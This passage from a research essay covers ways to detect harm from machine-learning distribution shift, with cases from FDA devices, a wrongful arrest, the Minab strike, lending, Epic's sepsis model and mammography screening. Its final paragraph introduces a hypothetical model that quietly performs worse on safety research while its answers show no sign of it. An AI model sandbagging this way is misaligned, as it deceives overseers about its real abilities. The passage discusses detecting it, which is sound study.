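Medical devices allow a different kind of estimate, because two separate systems collect reports about the same products. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized by August 2024. They searched the FDA's database of problem reports from manufacturers and health workers, and the safety notices that manufacturers had issued through regulators in 18 European countries.

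| Where the researchers found reports | Devices | Recalled devices |
|---|---|---|
| Both sources | 16 | 8 |
| US source only | 36 | 6 |
| European source only | 25 | 7 |
| Neither source | 826 | 22 |

The 826 devices in the last row were not all free of problems. Of these, 22 had been recalled, just over half of the 43 recalled devices. Some of the missing reports may exist under another name, since Ren and colleagues matched reports by manufacturer and product. A manufacturer might also have found a fault and recalled the device before any user complained.

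We can use the overlap between the two sources to estimate how many devices had problems that neither one flagged. This method, capture-recapture, works like estimating the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, applies it to incomplete logs of AI agents' actions.

The US source flagged 52 devices, the European source flagged 41, and 16 were in both. (Ren and colleagues' text mentions 39 devices with European notices, but their table adds up to 41.) So the US source caught 16 of the 41 European cases, or 39%. If it caught the same share of all devices with problems, its 52 devices are 39% of the total:

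total ≈ 52 × 41 / 16 ≈ 133.

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. Chapman's version corrects for small samples by adding one to each of the three counts and subtracting one at the end, and it gives about 130. The two sources together flagged 77 devices, so by the Lincoln-Petersen estimate they missed about 56.

The calculation assumes that appearing in one list does not make a device more likely to appear in the other. But a serious fault in a widely used scanner may well prompt reports in both the US and Europe, while a minor fault in a rarely used one prompts none. That would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. As Theodoro notes, the classical estimates also undercount when some cases are easier to catch than others. However, a device sold only in the US could never appear in the European list, and a product with two names might not be matched. Both would shrink the overlap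 and make the estimate too high.

The recalled devices allow a rough check of the formula because their true number, 43, is known. The US source included 14 of them, the European source included 15, and 8 were in both. The formula gives 14 × 15 / 8, or about 26, which is far too low for this group and suggests that the two sources tend to include the same devices. If the estimate of 133 were too low by the same proportion, the true total would be about 218. Recalled devices are few and probably unusual, so 218 only indicates how large the error could be.

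These figures show that a regulated industry with compulsory reporting can still have many faulty products with no visible report. The figures are not limited to generalization failures, because the reports also cover problems such as overheating and wrong labels.

### What medicine knows about missing reports

Doctors have studied the underreporting of harm for much longer than AI researchers have. They can sometimes measure it, because a hospital can monitor its patients, count harmful drug reactions, and compare that total with the number reported to the authorities.

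A 2006 review of such studies by Hazell and Shakir put under-reporting at 94%, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. At that rate, about one in 17 reactions is reported. *Hospital Pharmacists’ Perspectives on Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting* gives an upper figure of 95%.

Even serious reactions can go unreported. Canada had 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, over six years, and its national monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of them. Reporting rates were higher at an Australian hospital, which had reports for 71.6% of its 81 patients with severe skin reactions and 47.5% of its 80 patients with anaphylaxis, a dangerous allergic reaction.

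These cases had already passed the first filters, since someone had detected the reaction and a hospital had recorded it. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* likewise notes that, in general, a clinician may recognize a reaction at the bedside that nobody ever reports to the national system.

A doctor who suspects a drug reaction usually knows which drug the patient took and where to report it. Victims of AI failures, such as rejected loan or job applicants, often don't know which system was involved or where to report the harm, so a recording rate below 6% would not be surprising for these cases. Driverless-car crashes are much more likely to be recorded because reporting them is compulsory.

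Reporting rates in medicine vary too much to provide a single rate for AI. The Canadian and Australian figures for severe skin reactions differ by a factor of about 18, even though both concern conditions that are hard to overlook. To find the rate for a particular kind of AI failure, researchers would have to look for the harms directly, as the hospitals did, and then check how many were already on record.

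## Tracing a harm to a shift in the data

An investigator may know which machine learning product failed without knowing why. To attribute the failure to a distribution shift, the investigator has to compare the system's training data with the data it received in use, and injury reports rarely describe either.

### What an investigator needs

Suppose the skin-lesion program from earlier sections misses a melanoma. An investigator would need five kinds of evidence to show that the switch from clinic photographs to phone photographs caused the miss.

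| Evidence | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| The training data, or a good description | Whether the program had learned from phone photographs |
| The input at the time | Whether this picture came from a phone, and how clear it was |
| The true outcomes | Whether the lesion was cancer, and how often the program errs on similar pictures |
| The model version | Whether the clinic was using the program that the developer had tested |
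| Checks on users and hardware | Whether a nurse uploaded the wrong picture, or the camera was faulty |

Outsiders often lack a description of the data. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers every AI device the FDA cleared from September 1995 to July 2023. Many of the public summaries, which should contain the data supporting clearance, omitted demographic details and the study design. Nobody can use such a summary to show that an injured patient differed from the patients in the study.

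The model version matters because a product can keep its name while its software changes. According to the Reuters special report *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, the TruDi navigation system for sinus surgery had been on sale for about three years when its maker added machine learning in 2021. By then the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury, none of which machine learning could have caused. A report that names TruDi without giving a date or software version could describe the product before or after the change.

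Even the true outcomes can mislead if two hospitals define them differently. An expert group hosted by the UK's medicines regulator notes in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) that sepsis models do poorly when a hospital defines sepsis differently from the training data. This can happen even when the patients and the model's predictions are the same as before.

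Hardware is hard to rule out as the cause of a harm because a hardware change can itself shift the data. Rotalinti and colleagues describe an AI system for breast cancer screening whose recall rate, the share of women called back for more tests, tripled after a software update to the X-ray equipment. The update had changed the images but not the model. An engineer could correctly record this as an equipment problem, and a statistician could correctly record it as a covariate shift. If radiologists could still read the new images normally, then the equipment was working and the model had failed to generalize.

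### Splitting a rise in errors

An investigator who has data from both settings can estimate how much of the damage came from each kind of shift. Suppose a diagnostic program misdiagnosed 10% of younger patients and 20% of older ones in the developer's tests. Older patients made up 20% of those tested, so the overall error rate was 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20%, or 12%. A hospital where 60% of patients are older then adopts the program. If only the mix of patients had changed, the error rate would be 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20%, or 16%. The hospital's actual error rate is 22%. Of the 10 extra percentage points, 4 come from the changed mix and 6 from a changed relation between inputs and outcomes.

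Those 6 points are what is left over, so they include the effect of everything the calculation left out. A badly calibrated scanner or staff typing in the wrong blood pressure would add to them. Older patients who were sicker than those in the tests would also add to them, although that is a change in the patient mix that nobody measured. As Rotalinti and colleagues point out, a drop in performance does not by itself identify concept drift.

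The split can also depend on the order of the calculation, even with the same data. Suppose the hospital finds that the program still errs on 10% of younger patients but now errs on 30% of older ones, which gives the observed 22%. The calculation above changed the mix first. If the investigator instead first applies the new error rates to the old mix, the overall rate rises from 12% to only 14%. The changed relation then accounts for 2 points of the increase and the changed mix for 8.

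Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, handle this by comparing the two relations on a shared mix, S, made up mostly of the kinds of case that are common in both settings. Let P be the training setting and Q the setting in use, and let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the program's error rates for input x in each. Writing E_S for an average over the shared mix, and E_P and E_Q for averages over the other two, they split the rise in errors into three terms:

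E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]).

The middle term measures the changed relation, and the other two measure the changed mix. The shared mix weights each kind of case in proportion to pq / (p + q), where p and q are its shares in training and in use. This formula gives 0.8 × 0.4 / 1.2, or about 0.27, for younger patients and 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.15, for older ones, so the shared mix is 64% younger and 36% older. Only the older patients' error rate changed, by 10 points, so the changed relation accounts for 0.36 × 10, or 3.6 points.

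| Method | Points from the changed mix | Points from the changed relation |
|---|---|---|
| Change the mix first | 4 | 6 |
| Change the relation first | 8 | 2 |
| Shared mix | 6.4 | 3.6 |

If the error rate had risen by 6 points in both age groups, all three methods would have given 4 and 6. The methods disagree when the program gets worse mainly for patients who have become more common, which is quite likely in practice.

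Real patients differ in far more than age, so Cai and colleagues train a second model to predict whether each case comes from the training data or from the setting where the first model is used. Cases that the second model cannot confidently place count most towards the shared mix. The method needs correct outcomes from both settings, but only enough from the new one to test a model, not to train one.

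No method can compare the two relations for a kind of case that never occurred in training. If the skin-lesion program's training data had included no phone photographs, there would be no old error rate for them. Cai and colleagues attribute errors on such cases to the changed mix, which is a reasonable convention, but the data cannot show that the relation stayed the same.

### Which kind of shift does more damage

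*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to tabular data (records in rows and columns) from the US census and traffic measurements. It covered 169 pairs of settings, such as two states, where a model lost more than 8 percentage points of accuracy when moved from one to the other. The changed relation was the main cause in 80% of the pairs according to the introduction, and in 87.2% according to the results section.

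For example, a model that predicted incomes lost 10.3 points when it moved from California to Puerto Rico, and 89% of that loss came from the changed relation. When a taxi model moved from New York to Bogotá, all of the loss came from the changed relation. By contrast, a model of public health insurance coverage lost 6.4 points between 2010 and 2017, and only 13% of that loss came from the changed relation.

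Liu and colleagues suspect that the relation changes so often because tables leave out things that matter, such as local economic conditions. They expect this to be less common with images and text, where the input usually contains most of what the model needs. Their result is therefore more relevant to lending and insurance than to driverless cars. This is discouraging for anyone documenting harms there, because detecting a changed relation requires true outcomes, which lenders often lack.

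### Medical device reports

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) covers 823 AI devices and 943 problem reports in the FDA's database from 2010 to 2023.

Babic and colleagues calculate that more than 98% of the reports on AI devices concern fewer than five devices, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. The paper's table suggests a lower figure for AI devices, since the four largest product categories account for 776 of the 943 reports, or 82%. Either way, a few products account for most of the reports, though they caution that this may only mean the makers of those products are unusually diligent about reporting.

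The reports lack much of the evidence an investigator would need. None of the 943 gives the location of the event, so nobody can check whether the patients there resembled those in the training data. The date is missing from 32%, which makes it harder to work out the software version.

Counting the deaths in these reports would overstate the evidence of harm. Two reports record a death, and both concern the same blood glucose monitor. In one, a woman told the company that her husband had died, and it later became clear that the death was unrelated to the device. In the other, the user had many health problems and nothing indicated that the monitor was involved.

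Some reports attribute a person's mistake to the device. In January 2019, a heart-scan analysis found no problem in a patient who later had severe chest pain and needed an urgent procedure. The manufacturer reported an injury, but after investigating, it concluded that one of its analysts had made the mistake, not the software. One user of the glucose monitor got a wrong reading after using expired test strips, and the database lists that as a malfunction.

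The database also has no suitable place to report covariate shift or concept drift, because a change in a hospital's patients is not an "adverse event". A single case would also rarely reveal such a change. If a program gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the estimate may still have been sound, since 20% of such patients should be healthy. The problem would be clear across many patients, for example if only 30 of 100 patients given an 80% chance had the disease.

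The database may list some generalization failures as malfunctions. The largest group, with 319 reports, concerns a machine that identifies microbes by comparing a sample with a library of known profiles. Many of its errors appear to come from limitations of that library. A microbe missing from the library would be unlike any profile the machine had, so these errors could be generalization failures. Babic and colleagues could not tell from the reports how serious the errors were, or whether the machine was responsible for them.

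In another review, *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (npj Digital Medicine, 2024), Handley, Krevat and colleagues read 429 FDA reports on AI devices. They judged that 108 of the events (25.2%) might be related to the AI. For another 148 (34.5%), the reports did not contain enough information to decide, so investigators could not begin to ask whether a shift in the data was responsible. The share of events that might involve the AI is therefore between a quarter and three fifths, and only some of those would be generalization failures.

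### Wrongful arrests

The same relabelling happens outside medicine. In January 2020, police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man who lived near Detroit, on suspicion of stealing watches. Face recognition software had matched a still from a shop's security camera to his driving licence photo. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody, and prosecutors later dropped the charges. Hill (2020) reported the case in the New York Times article *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm*.

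Detroit's police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, with good reason. Detectives had asked a security contractor to pick the thief out of a set of photographs, although the contractor had seen only the same video. In 2024 the city paid Williams $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based on a face recognition match alone.

A distribution shift may also have contributed. The still was dim and grainy, so it could have been quite unlike the software's training pictures. Race could matter too, since Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) found in *Face Recognition Vendor Test* that many algorithms falsely matched Black and Asian faces far more often than white ones. Some algorithms from Asian developers had no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the training data make a difference.

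An investigator would need the software's training data and its error rates on similar stills to find out whether a shift in the data explains the false match of Williams. The police, the prosecutors and the city could all close the case without either. The case is accurately labeled "police error", but a search for generalization failures would not find it under that label.

### The school in Minab

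On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts differ. US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System, which used Anthropic's language model Claude.

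As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation, so most of the competing accounts come from unnamed officials. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that investigators had begun interviewing the service members involved and that the military had delayed a related intelligence review.

Many of them start with old data. The Air Force Times cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that the school's land was inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. Futurism relays a New York Times report that, according to preliminary findings, officers at US Central Command set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

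Other accounts blame the people who should have noticed that the site had changed. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, who said human analysts had missed the changes in the satellite images and public information about the school. They thought the site had probably come from a target list the military had built over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. The Decoder, summarizing a Los Angeles Times report, adds that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note and the military's computer systems did not share information. Officials told The New York Times that the strike was ultimately human error, whatever the investigation finds about AI.

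Some accounts give the software a larger role. O'Connor cites press reports that list over-reliance on AI as a cause, alongside outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's investigation found AI-assisted targeting had contributed. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets. Their statements don't establish that Maven selected the school, and in March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had.

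Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News that Claude did not draw up target lists. But The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

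These accounts could all be partly true. An old record could have stayed in a database because analysts missed the wall, and fast software could then have left reviewers too little time to catch the mistake.

The strike resembles concept drift, since the location stayed the same while the right answer changed from "base" to "school", but it was a generalization failure only if a learned model made the mistake. If Maven merely displayed an old database entry, the error was in the data, and better training would not have helped. If a model examined current images and classified the school as a military building because it had learned from different kinds of sites, it failed to generalize. To tell these cases apart, an investigator would need Maven's log for this target, the images and model version it used, and a record of what the reviewers saw, none of which is public.

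### Whether the shift matters

One objection is that this effort is misplaced because knowing which system was involved is enough. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) makes a version of this argument about Minab. It calls the question of whether an AI misidentified the school too narrow, because AI can amplify existing failures without creating the faulty intelligence. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, similarly told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the results afterwards, not in whether a human or a machine makes the decision.

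For many purposes, there is no need to trace a harm to a shift in the data. Williams won his settlement without anyone analysing the training data, and California could take Waymo's cars off its freeways without establishing why they had entered the construction zones. Linking harms to AI systems is also the more urgent problem, since for a third of their reports, Handley and colleagues could not tell whether the AI was involved. But a database that reliably linked 1,000 injuries to AI products would still not show how many were caused by generalization failures.

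The right fix also depends on the cause. Cai and colleagues describe a model that predicts whether people have jobs. Its predictions were correct for 70% of people in West Virginia, where its training data came from, but only 61% in Maryland. If the only difference is that Maryland has more of the kinds of people whose employment was already hard to predict, the developer can give such people more weight in the West Virginia data and retrain the model. If similar people have different chances of having a job in the two states, the developer may need to collect new data in Maryland or find additional inputs.

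A wrong diagnosis could do far more harm in a war. Since the strike, US Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. If Albergotti's sources are right, this makes sense, because software that compared old and new satellite images might well have noticed the wall. But if the officers had trusted their software too much, another automated check could make them even less likely to look for themselves.

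## Harms that show only against a comparison

The strike on the school in Minab had a date, a place and a death toll, so investigators knew what they had to explain. Many machine learning failures involve no such event. If a program misses a tumour, the patient falls ill with cancer, which also happens to patients no program has examined. If a lender's model wrongly refuses a good applicant, the refusal looks like any other.

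The harm in such cases is the difference between what happened and the *counterfactual*, what would have happened without the system or with a system that had not failed. Nobody can observe the counterfactual for a single person, but researchers can often estimate it for a group. This is harder when the system was used on everyone, when nobody learns how the people it turned away would have fared if accepted, or when its predictions changed the outcomes.

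### No group without the system

Suppose a hospital starts using a program to read all its scans, and deaths from one cancer rise from 50 to 60 a year. The program may have missed tumours, or more people may have had the disease. Because the program read every scan, the hospital has no comparison group from the same year. It could compare against the previous year, but the patients, staff and treatments may have changed since then, and one of those changes may be the shift that made the program fail.

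The same gap exists for a single decision. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that once a loan officer has decided with an AI's help, nobody can observe how that officer would have decided alone. Researchers can't rerun a person on old cases the way they can rerun a program.

### People the system turns away

A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases the defendant. If a judge relies on a faulty risk score and jails someone who would have come back, no record will show the mistake. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to explain *selective labels*, outcomes that are visible only for some people because of earlier human decisions.

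Lenders have the same problem. As *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes, a lender only sees whether an applicant defaults if it approves the loan and the applicant accepts the terms.

Suppose a lender's model approves 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 35 of them default. Of the 300 it refuses, 30 would have repaid. The next year, many newcomers to the country apply. They repay reliably but have short credit histories, which the model learned to treat as a bad sign. This is concept drift, because a short history no longer predicts default as it did in the training data. The model again refuses 300 of 1,000 applicants, but now 120 of those 300 would have repaid.

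| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 700 | 700 |
| Approved and defaulted | 35 | 35 |
| Recorded default rate | 5% | 5% |
| Refused | 300 | 300 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 30 | 120 |
| Share of creditworthy applicants refused | 4% | 15% |

The lender can see only the first four rows, which are identical in both years. Retraining would not help much, because the new data would include only approved borrowers and leave out the people the model was wrong about. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants systematically misstate how accurate and fair a credit model is for all applicants.

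D'Amour once advised a company that made very small loans and had this problem. The company could check the model's warnings against real repayments when the model was stricter than the loan officers, but if the model recommended someone the officers had refused, there was no loan to check. D'Amour also notes that the visible errors mostly cost the lender money, while the invisible ones mostly hurt applicants. A lender therefore has less reason to look for the invisible errors.

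To check whether it was refusing people who would repay, a lender could approve a random 30 of the 300 applicants it would otherwise refuse. About 3 of the 30 would repay if the test were run before the shift, and about 12 if it were run after. The test would be expensive because most of the 30 would default. A judge could not run a similar test by releasing dangerous defendants at random.

A cheaper method, which D'Amour credits to Ben-Michael and colleagues, compares two ways of making the decision. Suppose the lender randomly divides 2,000 applicants between two teams of loan officers and shows the model's scores to only one team. After the shift, the team with scores approves 700 of its 1,000 applicants, and 665 repay. The team without scores approves 780, and 735 repay. Random assignment gives both teams about the same number of creditworthy applicants, so even without knowing that number,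 the lender can infer that the team with scores refused about 70 more of them.

This works only if repayment depends on whether an applicant gets the loan, not on how the officer reached the decision. It also requires looking at more than the default rate, which is 5% for the team with scores and 5.8% for the other team. A manager who compared only those rates would prefer the model.

### Predictions that change the outcome

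A bank that considers an applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict.

Suppose a group of borrowers would have a 10% risk of default at the normal interest rate, and every percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point of real risk through higher interest. If the bank's model predicts 10%, then 15% of the borrowers default. The bank retrains the model on that result, so it predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. With more retraining, the predictions level off at 20%, because 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 20%. The model is now perfectly calibrated, but half of the defaults happen only because the bank used its predictions to set interest rates.

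In general, let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from using the model. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the penalty for a bad prediction on case Z, each round of retraining picks

θ_next = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_current).

Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if retraining leaves it unchanged. They prove that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if the penalty function is well behaved and people's outcomes don't react too strongly to changes in the model. In the bank example, the predictions would never settle below 100% if each percentage point of predicted risk added a full percentage point of real risk.

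*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this as a distribution shift caused by using the model. Retraining removes the prediction errors but not the extra defaults, so a bank that monitors only accuracy would think it had solved the problem.

Acting on a prediction can also prevent the predicted event. A hospital alarm might prompt a nurse to give antibiotics early enough that the patient never develops sepsis, and the alarm would then look false in the records. Measured accuracy can therefore fall because a system is working, or stay high while the system causes harm.

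### Epic's sepsis alarm

Epic's sepsis prediction tool, which used doctors' antibiotic orders as an input, is one of the best-studied failures of a machine learning system in real use. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company had developed and tested it on 405,000 patient encounters.

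*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested the model on past records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The records covered 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations (7%). The model had scored each patient every 15 minutes.

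The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The model's was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. With an alert at a score of 6 or higher, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, or 18%, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have to examine eight patients to find one case.

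Of the 843 sepsis patients the model flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. The other 660 had, with or without the help of an alert. The model was therefore of little use in finding patients doctors had overlooked.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The model thus learned to predict the cases that clinicians noticed, at the moment they noticed them. Singh did not accuse Epic of getting its numbers wrong. Epic responded that the alert threshold should be higher for doctors and nurses to reduce false alarms.

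In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how much the model depended on what clinicians had already done. They studied 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations and left out more and more of the later predictions.

| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
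| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before that and before staff ordered tests or treatment for it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model does slightly worse than guessing. Early predictions have less data to draw on, which may explain part of the drop, but the model also seems to have relied heavily on signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis.

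The Epic sepsis model's performance also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. This pattern is consistent with a distribution shift between hospitals.

These studies showed that the model performed poorly, but they did not measure how many patients it harmed. The model did not necessarily harm the patient in each of the 1,709 cases it missed. In 85% of the sepsis hospitalizations that Kamran and colleagues studied, clinicians had ordered tests or treatment before the patient met the criteria, so they must have recognized many of the cases that the model missed. The harmed patients are those who were treated later than they would have been without the model, perhaps because a low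 score reassured a doctor or false alarms distracted a nurse.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour of delay in treating sepsis to a 4% increase in mortality. But none of these studies measured how long the model delayed treatment, if at all.

### The alarm in the pandemic

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the sepsis model's alerts because nurses were getting too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later checked the nurses' complaints against data from four health systems, comparing the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%.

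Part of that rise came from cancelled operations, which left fewer and sicker patients in the hospitals. The number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. If the only change had been that patients who set off no alerts stayed at home, the hospitals would still have had 953 alerts a day, and the share would have risen to 14%. But they had 1,363 alerts a day, 43% more.

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, blame a distribution shift. They write that the alerts were spurious and that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept drift. They also mention changes in patient demographics, which would be covariate shift. One of the researchers chaired the hospital committee that made the decision.

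Wong and colleagues are more cautious, although Singh co-wrote both papers. They write only that a shift could have caused the increase, and they did not check whether the alerts were correct. COVID-19 patients were often extremely ill, so many of the extra alerts may have identified people in danger. Even correct alerts can be a nuisance in a hospital with too few staff to respond.

This is the closest case in the public record to a traced generalization failure in a widely used medical product. The date, the hospital, a named cause and the decision to turn the system off are all documented, but nobody has shown that the extra alerts, or their later absence, harmed a patient.

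### The second version

The switch-off was temporary. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied four health systems, including Michigan's, that all used the original model for live alerts until they adopted its successor. Epic released this second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and hospitals can adjust it using their own past patients' data. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 health care organizations still used the first version.

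The new version is clearly better, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems in 227,091 patient encounters, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. But when Wong and colleagues set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or get far too many alerts.

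Even this large study could not detect some of the most important failures, because it counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If both the model and the doctors missed a case and the patient never got treatment, the study did not count it as sepsis or as a miss. A lender has a similar gap in its data for applicants whose repayments it never sees.

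The alerts could also have affected the labels. If the alerts led doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics, more patients would have met the study's definition of sepsis, and the model would have seemed more accurate. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed similar to earlier rates, which suggests this effect was small. They did not study whether the new model reduced deaths.

### Mammograms in Sweden

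Deciding at random who gets the system gives the most reliable comparison. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, did this with nearly 106,000 women in Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. For half the women, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. For the other half, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them spot cancers.

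Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got a negative result.

Gommers and colleagues also counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between two screenings or within two years of the last one. Screening missed some of these cancers, and others are new. Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of new ones, so if screening missed more tumours in one group, that group should have a higher rate of interval cancers. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, or roughly 82 cancers against 93.

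Nobody could identify the 11 women who avoided an interval cancer, and the difference may be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. But it could not rule out an increase of, for example, 10%, which would be about nine additional cancers in a group this size. If a trial with 106,000 women can't detect a harm of that size, no doctor will notice it from individual patients.

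The comparison also covers only the period of the trial, so it cannot show the effect of later changes in equipment. Such changes could make this AI perform worse, as happened with the breast screening system whose recall rate tripled after a software update.

### Comparisons without a full trial

An organization that plans to introduce a system at all its sites can do so in stages and compare the sites that have it with those still waiting. Suppose one hospital starts using a sepsis alarm in January and another in July. By June, the death rate among sepsis patients has fallen from 20% to 17% at the first hospital and from 20% to 18% at the second, which has no alarm yet. Only one of the first hospital's three percentage points of improvement can then be credited to the alarm. The comparison is more trustworthy if the hospitals start in random order, since otherwise the best-run ones may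 go first. Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's model, so there were many opportunities to do this.

Another option is to run a model silently, so that it makes predictions the staff do not see. Finlayson and colleagues recommend this when a hospital introduces a model in a new setting. Because the predictions cannot influence treatment, their accuracy is easier to measure. But a silent run can't show whether staff would use the alerts well, and it is harder to arrange once people rely on a system. Wong and colleagues would have liked to test both versions of the sepsis model silently, but the hospitals depended on them for patient care.

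Researchers can sometimes find a comparison in a system that is already running. Since 2012, Wisconsin has used a program that predicts which pupils will not finish high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined its predictions for about 215,000 pupils. The program ranked the pupils well. Nearly 97% of those it labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of those it labelled high-risk.

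Good predictions don't prove that the program helped anyone. Pupils labelled high-risk were supposed to get help such as tutoring first, and if that help worked, the prediction would look wrong. To measure the label's effect, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just on either side of the cutoff, who were almost identical except that only those on one side were labelled high-risk.

The label seemed to raise the chance of graduating on time by about 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 12, so the program may have helped a good deal or not at all. The estimate applies only to pupils near the cutoff. An earlier randomized trial of such programs in 73 schools found slightly less chronic absence after a year, but no effect on its other measures.

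The Wisconsin program also gave different scores to white and non-white pupils who were equally at risk. Among pupils whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, white pupils scored about 0.35 and non-white pupils about 0.6. Schools that followed the scores would have helped the white pupils first, and a pupil who missed out on tutoring would have had no reason to suspect the program. Perdomo and colleagues could not tell whether it had widened the gap in graduation rates.

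### The same task under two descriptions

A comparison can also reveal that an AI system is performing below its ability. Suppose a company suspects that its model performs worse on safety research than on other research, though its answers show no sign of this. Research often fails for ordinary reasons, so a few bad results would be weak evidence.

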